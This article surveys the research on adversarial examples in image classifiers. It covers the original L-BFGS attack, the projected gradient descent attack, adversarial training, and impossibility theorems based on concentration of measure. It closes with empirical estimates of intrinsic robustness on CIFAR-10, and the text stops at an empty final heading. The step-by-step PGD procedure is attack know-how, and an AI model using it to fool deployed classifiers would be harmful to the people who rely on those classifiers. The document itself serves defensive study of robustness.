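# Can adversarial examples be eliminated? Whether vulnerability is an inherent cost of high-dimensional learned representations

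## What is an adversarial example, and what would count as eliminating it?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a trained model gets it wrong, even though the correct answer is still the same. In the standard case, an attacker takes a photograph that a network classifies correctly and shifts the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the network then puts the picture in an unrelated class. Since 2013 researchers have disputed whether anyone can remove this weakness or only make it rarer. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about what would count as removing it.

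Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took a trained classifier and an image x, chose a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r, measured by Euclidean length, that made the network classify x + r as l while keeping every pixel in its valid range. This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so they approximated it by using a standard numerical optimiser (L-BFGS) to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss on l. The loss, which training also minimises, is small when the network gives l a high probability. They varied the weight between the two terms to look for the smallest change that still produced the wrong label.

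They tried this on small networks for MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits), on AlexNet, which classifies photographs from the large ImageNet collection, and on a network with about a billion parameters trained on YouTube images. It worked on every sample. They made AlexNet label randomly chosen photographs "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The size of the changes alone does not explain the effect, because a network still classified about half the digits correctly under random noise strong enough to make them hardly readable, while deliberate changes a small fraction as strong reduced its accuracy to zero.

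Szegedy and colleagues also tested whether images altered to fool one network would fool another trained on different data. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves, trained a network on each, and gave the second network test images altered to fool the first. At the smallest effective distortion, about 0.06, the second network misclassified 5.9% of them, compared with 2.4% under random noise of the same size. When they scaled the same changes up to 0.1, it misclassified 43%, compared with 2.7% under noise. The transfer is partial, and weak at the smallest distortions, but a direction that harms one network tends to harm another trained on none of the same images. They tentatively suggested that adversarial examples are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely scattered that one lies near almost every test image.

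Evasion attacks are older than the term "adversarial example". *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) used gradient descent under a distance limit to get malicious PDF files past a linear detector with as few as five to ten added keywords. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) pointed out that linear classifiers are vulnerable too, and argued against the view that the weakness comes from the depth of neural networks.

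### Budgets, threat models and two kinds of accuracy

The original search minimises the size of the change. Most later work instead fixes a maximum size in advance and counts how often the model fails on changes within that limit. This requires a norm, a way of measuring size.

The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in 3,072-dimensional space. The ℓ∞ norm of a change to an image is the most that any one of those numbers moves. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in the chosen norm.

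The common ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each of an image's 3,072 values by at most 8, about 3% of the range. The common ℓ2 budget is 0.5, with values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The two budgets permit quite different attacks. Changing every value by the full 8/255 makes a change of Euclidean length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. An attacker with the ℓ2 budget can change a single value by half its range, leaving the rest unchanged.

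A threat model specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust models, assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the network completely. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs. *Can We Rely on AI?* (Higham, 2023), a survey, separates attacks by aim. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong class, as in the ostrich example, while in an untargeted attack any wrong class will do.

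The leaderboard uses budgets that earlier researchers chose so that no allowed change should alter an image's correct label. Croce and colleagues call robustness to such changes necessary but not sufficient. The budgets exclude some changes that a person would hardly notice. Sliding a photograph sideways by one pixel, for example, can change many colour values by far more than 8.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed change, so an image counts as an error if even one allowed change causes a misclassification. Checking every change is infeasible, because the ℓ∞ budget allows 17 values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, which gives roughly 10^3,780 versions of that image. Calculating robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks,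 which means that the computation required by every known method grows explosively with the size of the problem.

Researchers can put upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy. An attack gives an upper bound, since a stronger attack might have broken more images. Proofs that no allowed change alters a correct prediction give a lower bound, which is often far too low. The leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, three of which use the network's gradients while the fourth is black-box. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard reaches 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5% clean accuracy.

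### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

To train a network, a computer works out how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to lower it. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, turns this round: the weights stay fixed and the pixels move so as to raise the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, build their work on it. One step is

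xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y) )

where θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label, L for the loss and α for the step size. The gradient ∇ₓL is a list of 3,072 slopes, one for each colour value, and Π is a projection back into the allowed region. The whole attack runs as follows.

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the slope of the loss with respect to every colour value.
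3. Keep only the sign of each slope, and move each value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any value that has strayed more than ε from its original back to the limit, and keep every value in the valid range.
5. Repeat from the second step a set number of times, then check the label.

Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 images attacked in seven steps of size 2, with a budget of 8 for the change to each colour value. Suppose a colour value is 100 in the original image and the random start moves it to 103. If the slope of the loss with respect to that value stays positive, the first two steps raise it to 105 and then 107. The third step would raise it to 109, but the projection cuts it to 108, where it stays for the remaining steps.

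PGD can miss adversarial examples because the loss has many peaks and each run climbs only one of them. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times around each of several test images and found that the peaks were far apart but very similar in height. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist.

Their defence, adversarial training, puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training chooses weights that minimise the average loss on the data. Adversarial training minimises the average loss on the worst allowed version of the data:

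min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the perturbation and E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current network and updates the weights on the attacked images. It repeats the attack at every step because the old perturbations no longer suit the new weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this update when the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for these networks, so the justification for the method is the observation that the adversarial loss still falls steadily.

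If that expression came close to zero, an allowed change could fool the network on hardly any input. The results fell well short of that. The larger CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network was accurate on 56.1% of inputs under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. All three tests used the same weights and differed only in the attacker's effort, so robust accuracy measured by attacks is an upper estimate.

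### Three definitions of the error

Changing an input might also change its correct answer, so there is more than one way to define a model's error on the altered input. Write h(x) for the model's answer, c(x) for the correct answer and x′ for the altered input. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in the literature, which differ in what they compare with h(x′).

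- Prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x). The model's answer differs from its answer on the original.
- Error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The model is wrong about the altered input.
- Corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x). The model no longer recovers the correct answer for the original.

The definitions coincide if the model classifies the original input correctly and no allowed change alters the correct answer. Diochnos and colleagues call the second condition truth proximity. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, judge that both conditions nearly hold for accurate classifiers and small changes, so the choice of definition matters little in practice.

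In theory, the choice of definition matters a good deal. Suppose a perfect classifier is given an input near the border between two classes, and a small change to the input alters its true class. The classifier correctly changes its answer. The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions count the changed input as an adversarial example, but under the error-region definition a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples at any perturbation budget.

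The definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction. In a toy problem from the same paper, inputs are strings of bits, and the correct answer is yes if every bit on a certain list is 1. Suppose the true list has 10 bits and the model has learnt a list of 100. The model answers no to nearly every input, and an attacker must flip about 50 bits on average to change its answer, so the model looks very robust when measured by prediction change. But the attacker needs at most 11 flips on average to reach an input that the model gets wrong, according to the formula that Diochnos and colleagues derive.

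Public benchmarks use the corrupted-instance test, which compares the answer on the attacked image with the label of the original. This is harmless as long as truth proximity holds, but *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) gives reason to doubt that it always does at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people CIFAR-10 images that AutoAttack had altered to fool a highly robust network, and estimated that roughly 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label. The study was small, but if the estimate is about right, benchmarks count some answers as wrong that a person would also give.

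All three definitions concern whether a bad input exists within the allowed distance of the original, not how hard it is to find. Even if one exists, finding it could in principle be infeasible.

### Four meanings of "eliminated"

By the strictest definition, adversarial examples are eliminated when there is a proof, for each test input, that no perturbation within the budget changes the correct prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs with such a proof. Szegedy and colleagues suggested one approach, which uses the Lipschitz constant, the greatest rate at which a function's output can change per unit change of input. Multiplying the upper bounds for a network's layers gives an upper bound for the whole network. A small enough bound would rule out adversarial examples, but the figures they list for AlexNet's eight main layers multiply to about 790,000, which is too large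 to show whether adversarial examples exist.

Proving that a model is robust doesn't count as eliminating adversarial examples unless the model is also accurate. A model that labels every picture "cat" never changes its prediction under any attack, but it is right on only a tenth of CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues saw this failure in practice when small networks trained against PGD settled on a single fixed class.

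Elimination could mean *robust accuracy equal to clean accuracy*, where the clean accuracy is either the model's own or that of the best ordinary model. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's count falls 18 points short of the first standard and 24 points short of the second. Both gaps may be larger, because AutoAttack gives only an upper estimate of robust accuracy.

Another standard is that a model should err only where people also err. If about a tenth of attacked images no longer look like their label to people, a model with 90% robust accuracy might have nothing left to fix, though it would still fail the test of equal accuracies. This is the natural standard for anyone who objects that networks fail where people do not. Applying it requires experiments on people, and any mistake that people share doesn't count against the model.

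By one standard, adversarial examples are eliminated if no attacker can find them with the knowledge and computing power that the threat model grants, even if many exist. Mądry and colleagues compare this with cryptography, where security usually means security against an opponent with limited computing time. A proof that no allowed change produces an adversarial example would also meet this standard, but only for changes within the proof's budget. Meeting the standard doesn't prove that no adversarial examples exist, and if the only evidence is that past attacks failed, a better attack can overturn the claim.

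### Three meanings of "inherent"

Several theoretical papers argue that in high-dimensional spaces, most points must lie close to a class boundary or a region of error, whatever the classifier. If that holds for photographs, no architecture or training method can prevent adversarial examples, and human vision, treated as a classifier of the same images, is vulnerable too. Every such theorem rests on assumptions about the data, and Higham observes that one can avoid an inevitability theorem's conclusion by making one of its assumptions fail.

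A robust network might exist even though the usual training procedures keep producing fragile ones. Higham cites a theorem of this type by Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, which shows that training a network of fixed architecture must leave some cases of inaccuracy or instability. Stable networks do exist, according to their paper's title. The remedy would then be to change the architecture or training method and leave the data as they are.

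Vulnerability could be inherent *at feasible levels of computation*, meaning that training might be able to produce a robust network, but only with more computation than anyone can supply. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance on attacked CIFAR-10 images would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors from 2024. Their own largest training run used a little over 10^21, so the estimate extrapolates by a factor of nearly a billion. It also assumes current training methods, and a more efficient algorithm would lower it.

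An observation can fit more than one of these readings. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that adversarial examples became easier to construct as they raised the resolution of the same images. They left open whether the cause is the geometry of the data, which would affect any classifier, or the architecture of the networks they tested.

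## Does high dimension alone make adversarial examples unavoidable?

The simplest argument that high dimension is to blame concerns linear classifiers, which multiply each input value by a weight, add up the products and pick a class according to whether the total exceeds a threshold. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that an attacker can make thousands of tiny changes add up. If the attacker may change each value by at most ε, the best attack moves every value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. With n values and weights of average size m, the total shifts by εmn.

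A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at ε = 8/255 this aligned attack shifts the total by about 96m. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most contributions cancel, and the total typically shifts by about εm√n, or 1.7m, for weights of similar size. The attack therefore shifts the total about √n times as far as the noise does, which is 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 times for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same effect to make them misclassify images.

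In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found adversarial examples for about 90% of test images. On each of those images, they tried 2,000 random changes of up to five times the length of the successful attack. Only 2.6% of the images were misclassified even once, rising to 41% at ten times the length. They also proved that if the class boundary near an image is flat, the chance that random noise crosses it shrinks exponentially with dimension. The 41% result doesn't fit this flat model well. In 3,072 dimensions, noise ten times as long as the shortest attack should cross a flat boundary less than once in ten million tries, so either the boundaries curve or the attacks missed shorter routes.

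The linear argument does not show that every classifier is vulnerable, because a shift of 96m changes the classification only if the total for the unaltered image lies within 96m of the threshold. Suppose every value is 0.2 in one class of images and 0.8 in the other, and the classifier averages the values. Each weight is then 1/n, and the aligned attack moves the average by 8/255, or about 0.03, however many values there are. A threshold halfway between the classes is 0.3 away from each, so the attack fails. A proof that covers all classifiers therefore has to start from the properties of the data.

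### Concentration of measure

Several such proofs appeared in 2018, and they all use the fact that almost every point on a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator, whichever direction is chosen as north. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√n in size, or 0.045 in 500 dimensions.

If the southern half of the sphere is enlarged to include every point within a distance of 0.1, measured along the surface, it covers 55% of the sphere in three dimensions and at least 94% in 500 dimensions. At a distance of 0.2, it covers at least about 99.997% in 500 dimensions. The figures for 500 dimensions come from a bound that Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) take from earlier mathematics in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*. An *isoperimetric inequality* shows that, of all sets that cover half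 the sphere, the half-sphere grows least when enlarged in this way. Any set that covers half of a high-dimensional sphere, in one piece or scattered, is therefore close to nearly every point on the sphere.

This property is called concentration of measure, and many distributions besides the uniform distribution on the sphere have it. The concentration function, α(b), is the largest probability that can lie farther than b from a set whose own probability is at least one half. A distribution is concentrated if α(b) is tiny even when b is small compared with the usual distance between two points drawn from it.

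### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), better known as *Adversarial Spheres*, introduced a dataset simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The task is to tell which sphere the point is on. Comparing the point's distance from the centre with 1.15 always gives the right answer.

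The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points and tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere. It made no errors. They then attacked it with projected gradient descent, rescaling the point after each step to its original distance from the centre. This kept the point on its own sphere, so its correct label could not change and it was as legitimate an input as any other. The attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When the researchers repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors, though it may have missed some.

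Gilmer and colleagues then proved that no model could do much better at a given error rate. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a normal distribution has a share μ left in its upper tail. The proof asks where a model should put its errors to keep them as far as possible from everything else. By an isoperimetric inequality, the best arrangement is a single cap around one pole. A coordinate of a random point is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√n, so a cap that holds 1% of the sphere starts 2.33 standard deviations above the equator. In 500 dimensions this is a height of 0.10. Most points are near the equator, so they are only about 0.10 from the cap.

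With one error in a million, the bound is 0.21, so cutting the error rate by a factor of 10,000 only doubles the bound. For the average distance to reach 0.3, the width of the gap between the spheres, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 100 billion.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks, with three architectures and five training set sizes, and measured each network's error rate and the average distance from typical points to the nearest error at various points in training. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance was close to the theoretical maximum for that error rate, both for a small network and for one with 29 million parameters. On this dataset, only greater accuracy could have moved the errors much further from typical points.

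A perfect classifier escapes the theorem, since the bound grows without limit as μ approaches zero. One of the three architectures showed that training can reach perfection. This *quadratic network* squares the values in its single hidden layer before adding them up. After a suitable rotation of the input z, its output is

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1

and the sign of the output gives the answer. The network is perfect if and only if all 500 coefficients lie between 1/1.3², or 0.59, and 1. When every training step used fresh points, all 500 ended up in that range and the network had no adversarial examples.

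When Gilmer and colleagues trained the same network on a fixed set of one million points, it again made no errors on 10 million samples from each sphere, but most of its coefficients were wrong. The paper gives two counts of wrong coefficients, 325 and 394 out of 500, and two estimates of the error rate, 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹¹. A random point's length is spread over all 500 directions, so coefficients that are too high and too low average out. But an attacker can shift the point's length into the directions with wrong coefficients. If one coefficient is 1.2, the network outputs 0.2 for a point on the inner sphere that lies entirely along that direction, and wrongly classifies it as on the outer sphere.

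Gilmer and colleagues set all the coefficients to correct values, giving a perfect solution, and then continued training. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps the attack found errors again. High dimension makes this kind of failure easy, because with 500 coefficients there are a great many ways for individual values to be wrong while the network is still right on average. But the failure came from the training objective and the limited data, and a robust network of the same size existed throughout.

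### Any concentrated distribution

The sphere is one example of a general result. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody proved in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) that on any concentrated distribution, a classifier with a small but fixed error rate has an error close to almost every input. The proof has two steps and starts from an error region with probability greater than α(b).

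1. Suppose that at most half of all inputs lay within b of an error. The remaining inputs, all farther than b from any error, would have a probability of at least one half, so all but α(b) of the distribution would lie within b of them. The error region is larger than α(b), so part of it would too, which is a contradiction. More than half of all inputs must therefore lie within b of an error.
2. The inputs found in the first step now form a set with a probability of more than one half. Enlarging that set by a further distance b₂ takes in everything except a share of at most α(b₂).

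Both distances depend on the distribution. If distances are scaled so that two random points are typically about 1 apart, the attacker needs a change proportional to 1/√n for a class of distributions called *normal Lévy families*. These include the uniform distributions on the sphere and the cube, the multidimensional normal distribution, and, when distance is measured as the share of coordinates that differ, any distribution whose coordinates vary independently.

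The paper quotes an inequality of Talagrand's that applies when input values are independent. It implies that if a classifier has 1% error on inputs with 3,072 values, an attacker can reach an error from 99% of inputs by changing about 170 values (5.5%). For inputs with 150,528 values, as in a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, changing about 1,180 values (less than 1%) is enough. These figures describe an idealised input, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent.

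The main theorem uses the error-region definition, so it doesn't cover perfect classifiers. It applies even when the error rate falls as dimension grows, as long as the rate falls more slowly than exponentially. Mahloujifar and colleagues also extend their bounds to the prediction-change definition, under which a perfect classifier can have adversarial examples.

These proofs show that an error exists nearby, but not that an attacker can find it. For inputs with independent coordinates, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) presents attacks that find one in polynomial time, meaning that the computation grows no faster than some fixed power of the dimension. The attacks work whenever the initial error rate is not vanishingly small, so in that setting a defender cannot rely on the search being infeasible.

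### Images as points in a cube

Shafahi and colleagues proved a theorem that applies to perfect classifiers and doesn't require independent pixels. Rescale colour values to run from 0 to 1, and every CIFAR-10 image becomes a point in a cube with 3,072 dimensions and sides of length 1. Take one class of images, and let U be the highest value that its probability density reaches anywhere in the cube, where a perfectly even spread has density 1. Suppose that the classifier assigns at most half the cube's volume to this class. Then a random image from the class is either misclassified already or within a Euclidean distance ε of a point that the classifier assigns to another class, with probability at least

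1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

(The paper's simplified formula has 2πε² in the exponent, but its own general inequality yields πε², which gives a weaker guarantee.)

The proof resembles the argument for the sphere. The points that the classifier assigns to other classes fill at least half the cube. Expanding that region by ε covers all of the cube except a volume of at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε). Only images in the remaining volume are safe from perturbations of size up to ε, and if a class has density at most U, the fraction of its images there is at most U times that volume.

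The dimension n does not appear in the formula. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is over 99% whether the cube has a hundred dimensions or a million. The cube's diagonal has length √n, about 55 for CIFAR-10, so a distance of 1 is short by comparison, and increasingly so as n grows.

The case U = 1 is a little misleading because the class fills the whole cube evenly, so a classifier that assigns it half the cube must misclassify at least half its images. If two classes instead fill half the cube each, then U = 2 and a perfect classifier exists. By the theorem, at least 98.6% of images still lie within a distance of 1 of the other class, but an image altered enough to cross into the other half really does belong to the other class. The theorem proves that the classifier's answer must change nearby, but not whether the correct answer changes too.

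The guarantee then depends on the density bound, U. If U is 10^100, the formula gives a negative number, and so no guarantee, until ε reaches about 8.5. Values this large arise easily in 3,072 dimensions. A class that spreads evenly over only 93% of the range of each colour value has a U of about 10^97. If it uses only half of each range, U is about 10^925 and the guarantee starts at an ε of 26. U can therefore grow exponentially with dimension and cancel the effect that dimension would otherwise have.

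The theorem is also weak for the ℓ∞ norm, where the same formula gives no guarantee at ε = 8/255 even when U = 1. Shafahi and colleagues gave examples showing that a better proof would not remove this weakness.

They also proved that more pixels need not mean more vulnerability. Replacing each pixel of a 28 × 28 MNIST digit with a b × b block of identical pixels multiplies the dimension by b² and the Euclidean length of the image by b. The smallest size of change at which every possible classifier can be fooled also grows by exactly a factor of b, so it stays the same relative to the length of the image. One half of the proof is simple. A classifier for the large images can average each block back into one pixel and then apply a robust classifier for small images, and the averaging shrinks any attack by at least a factor of b.

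Networks trained in the ordinary way nevertheless became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits. The theorem rules out the data as the cause, which leaves the training. This is relevant to the work of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who found the same trend with resolution but left the cause open. Shafahi and colleagues also compared CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions, with digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, which have 3,136, and found CIFAR-10 classifiers far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute at least part of the difference to CIFAR-10's greater variety, which means a lower U.

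### Images from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, made a different assumption about the data. They supposed that a function g, called a generator, produces every image from a list of d random numbers, each with a standard normal distribution. Programs that synthesise pictures often work this way. The generator must be smooth, so that a small change in the random numbers makes only a small change in the image. If L is the Lipschitz constant of g, and no class holds more than half the images, then the share of images that have a differently classified image within a distance η is at least

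1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2)

At η = 2L this is more than 80%. After rescaling, the average image has a length of about √d, so with L = 1 a change of this size is about 20% of the image's length when d = 100 and 2% when d = 10,000. The result depends on d, the number of directions in which the images really vary, and not on the number of pixels.

This theorem covers every classifier, including a perfect one, and uses the prediction-change definition. The generator could have produced the altered image, so the attack does not depend on unrealistic inputs. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that two accurate classifiers share adversarial perturbations. If two classifiers disagree on 1% of images, some single change of length 3L alters both answers on at least 96% of images, provided no class is close to half the data. This helps explain why attacks transfer between networks, but it shows only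 that a shared change exists. An attacker working on one network might find a different change.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained a generator with d = 100 and calculated that a quarter of images must have an adversarial change no longer than a tenth of the image's length. For a mid-grey image, whose length is about 28, that limit is 2.8, more than five times the common ℓ2 budget of 0.5. On a quarter of images, changes of 0.2% of the image's length, about 50 times smaller than the bound, fooled the adversarially trained network they tested. If the generator is a fair model of CIFAR-10, geometry accounts for very little of that network's vulnerability.

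Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2018), in *Intrinsic Geometric Vulnerability of High-Dimensional Artificial Intelligence*, instead attribute vulnerability to the gap between d and the number of pixels. If images occupy only a low-dimensional surface in pixel space, training determines the classifier's answers on that surface but leaves them more or less arbitrary just off it. Thousands of directions lead away from the surface, so a small change along one of them will probably produce a wrong answer. Bortolussi and Sanguinetti argue this intuitively, without a proof, but conclude that classifiers that perform well are inevitably vulnerable.

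A construction by Fawzi and colleagues counts against that conclusion. It modifies any classifier so that, before classifying an input that lies off the sheet, it replaces the input with the nearest image the generator can produce. The modified classifier gives the same answers on real images, and an arbitrary change that fools it must be at least half as large as the smallest change that fools it while staying on the sheet. Ordinary training may produce weakness off the sheet, but some classifier always avoids most of it. Finding the nearest image may take a lot of computation.

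### What the proofs establish if their assumptions hold

If images had a low enough U, or came from a smooth enough generator with a large enough d, no architecture, training method or amount of computing power could make a classifier robust beyond the distances in the theorems. Certified accuracy would have the same ceiling, because a classifier can't be proved robust where it isn't. Under the results of Gilmer and Mahloujifar and their colleagues, the only remedy would be to make fewer errors on ordinary inputs. The spheres example shows that robustness would improve slowly this way unless training eliminated errors entirely.

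Each theorem applies only when the input can be changed by more than a certain distance, and the theorem's assumptions determine whether that distance is small enough to matter. The distance is measured by a mathematical norm, and none of the proofs shows that a person would fail to notice the change. Fawzi and colleagues leave that as an open problem.

Both theorems that cover perfect classifiers also apply to human vision, so under their assumptions small changes would alter people's answers too. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if people withstand all small changes, then no smooth generator with a large d can describe natural images, so the theorem that assumes one would not apply to them.

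## Do real images meet the conditions of the impossibility proofs?

The 2018 proofs assume that images are distributed in particular ways, which researchers can check on real image datasets. The easiest assumption to check is concentration of measure, which is used to prove that if a classifier has a small but fixed error rate, almost every input is close to one it gets wrong.

### Searching for the set that grows least

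If a classifier errs on a set E of images, an attacker with budget ε can make it fail on the whole of E enlarged by ε. How much probability the enlarged set holds depends on the shape and position of E. The least it can hold, if E has a probability of at least α, is

h(α, ε) = min { μ(E_ε) : μ(E) ≥ α }

where μ is probability and E_ε is the enlarged set. Under the error-region definition, no classifier with a clean error of α or more can have a robust accuracy above 1 − h(α, ε).

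Nobody knows the probability distribution of natural images or can search every possible set. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used a sample of images in place of the distribution and searched only sets with simple shapes, because a flexible set can overfit the sample. When they let a neural network define the sets, the results did not carry over to new images. For the ℓ∞ norm, they put boxes around the densest clusters of images and took everything outside the boxes as the error set, because a set that touches a dense cluster soon covers it when enlarged. Apart from sampling error, any set they found gives an upper limit for h, which a better search can only lower.

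They assumed a clean error of 5% on CIFAR-10, roughly that of the best classifiers. At ε = 8/255, the best set they found held 5.9% of test images before enlargement and 18.1% after it. They also ran the search at 12.7%, the clean error of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, and found a set that held 29.2% after enlargement. Attacks made that network fail on 53.0% of images, so concentration could account for little more than half of its failures. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the enlarged set held 8.3% of images and attacks caused failures on 10.7%, so concentration seemed able to account for most of the failures.

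Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) showed in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* that much of what remained came from the weakness of the search. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Under a standard normal distribution with Euclidean distance, no set of equal probability gains less probability when enlarged than a half-space does. Enlarging a half-space only shifts its boundary, so the added images are easy to count. The researchers started from the directions along which the images vary most, which leaves few images in the thin slab that the enlargement adds.

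They first tried both searches on artificial data with 784 independent normal coordinates, where theory gives the right answer. For a set of 5% and a budget of one standard deviation, the answer is about 26.0%. The half-space search returned 26.4% and the box search 89.8%. On CIFAR-10, with an assumed clean error of 5%, the two searches gave these estimates of the smallest possible adversarial error:

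| ℓ∞ budget | Boxes | Half-spaces |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| 4/255 | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |

At 8/255, concentration therefore forces a classifier with 5% clean error to fail on only about one more image in a hundred under attack. The most robust network in Bunzel's count, which has 6.4% clean error, fails on 24.7% of images under attack. The MNIST estimate at ε = 0.3 also fell, from 7.2% to 1.75% at an assumed clean error of 1%, so the earlier near-match was an artefact of the box search. Prescott and colleagues concluded that concentration is not an important cause of existing classifiers' vulnerability on these benchmarks.

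### Errors that no trained network would make

The 6.3% figure is for a hypothetical classifier that misclassifies every image in the half-space and no others. Building it would require the correct answer for every image, which is what training is supposed to find. Suppose the half-space contained the images whose top left pixel is very bright. An attacker who can change that pixel by only 8 could push few other images into the set, so a classifier that erred on exactly these images would be robust. But no known training method would produce one, and Prescott and colleagues acknowledge that such a classifier may not be learnable.

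Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, objected to the whole approach because the function h depends only on where the images lie, not on how they are labelled. Their example is two round clouds of points, one for each class, with the true boundary halfway between them. The set that grows least is a half-space at the far side of one cloud, where every point and all its neighbours belong to the same class. Any sensible classifier gets these points right and makes its mistakes near the boundary.

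They therefore restricted the search to sets of images that people find ambiguous. Their measure, label uncertainty, uses a dataset called CIFAR-10H, in which many people labelled each CIFAR-10 test image. The score of an image is

1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (share who chose the most popular other label)

If 70% of people call a picture labelled "cat" a cat and 30% call it a dog, the score is 0.6. The score is 0 when everyone agrees with the official label and 2 when everyone chooses the same alternative label. Over 80% of the test images score below 0.1. The images that leading robust networks misclassified scored between 0.17 and 0.23 on average, so Zhang and Evans required the error set to average at least 0.17.

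For a clean error of about 8% and perturbations of up to 8/255, this restriction lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy from about 90% to about 82%. The best network at the time reached 66%, so the restriction explained about a third of the gap between 66% and 90%. That share may be an overestimate, because the 90% was calculated with half-spaces and the 82% with unions of cubes, and the change of shape may account for part of the difference. The 82% limit also applies only to classifiers whose mistakes are as ambiguous as those of the networks of 2021.

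Another of their experiments suggests that ambiguous images play a small part. They let a robust network decline to answer on the 2% of images with the highest scores, and its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. It could not have risen above 60.7% even if the network had failed on all of those images. The network failed on most of them, but they make up only a small share of its failures.

### When can a robust classifier exist?

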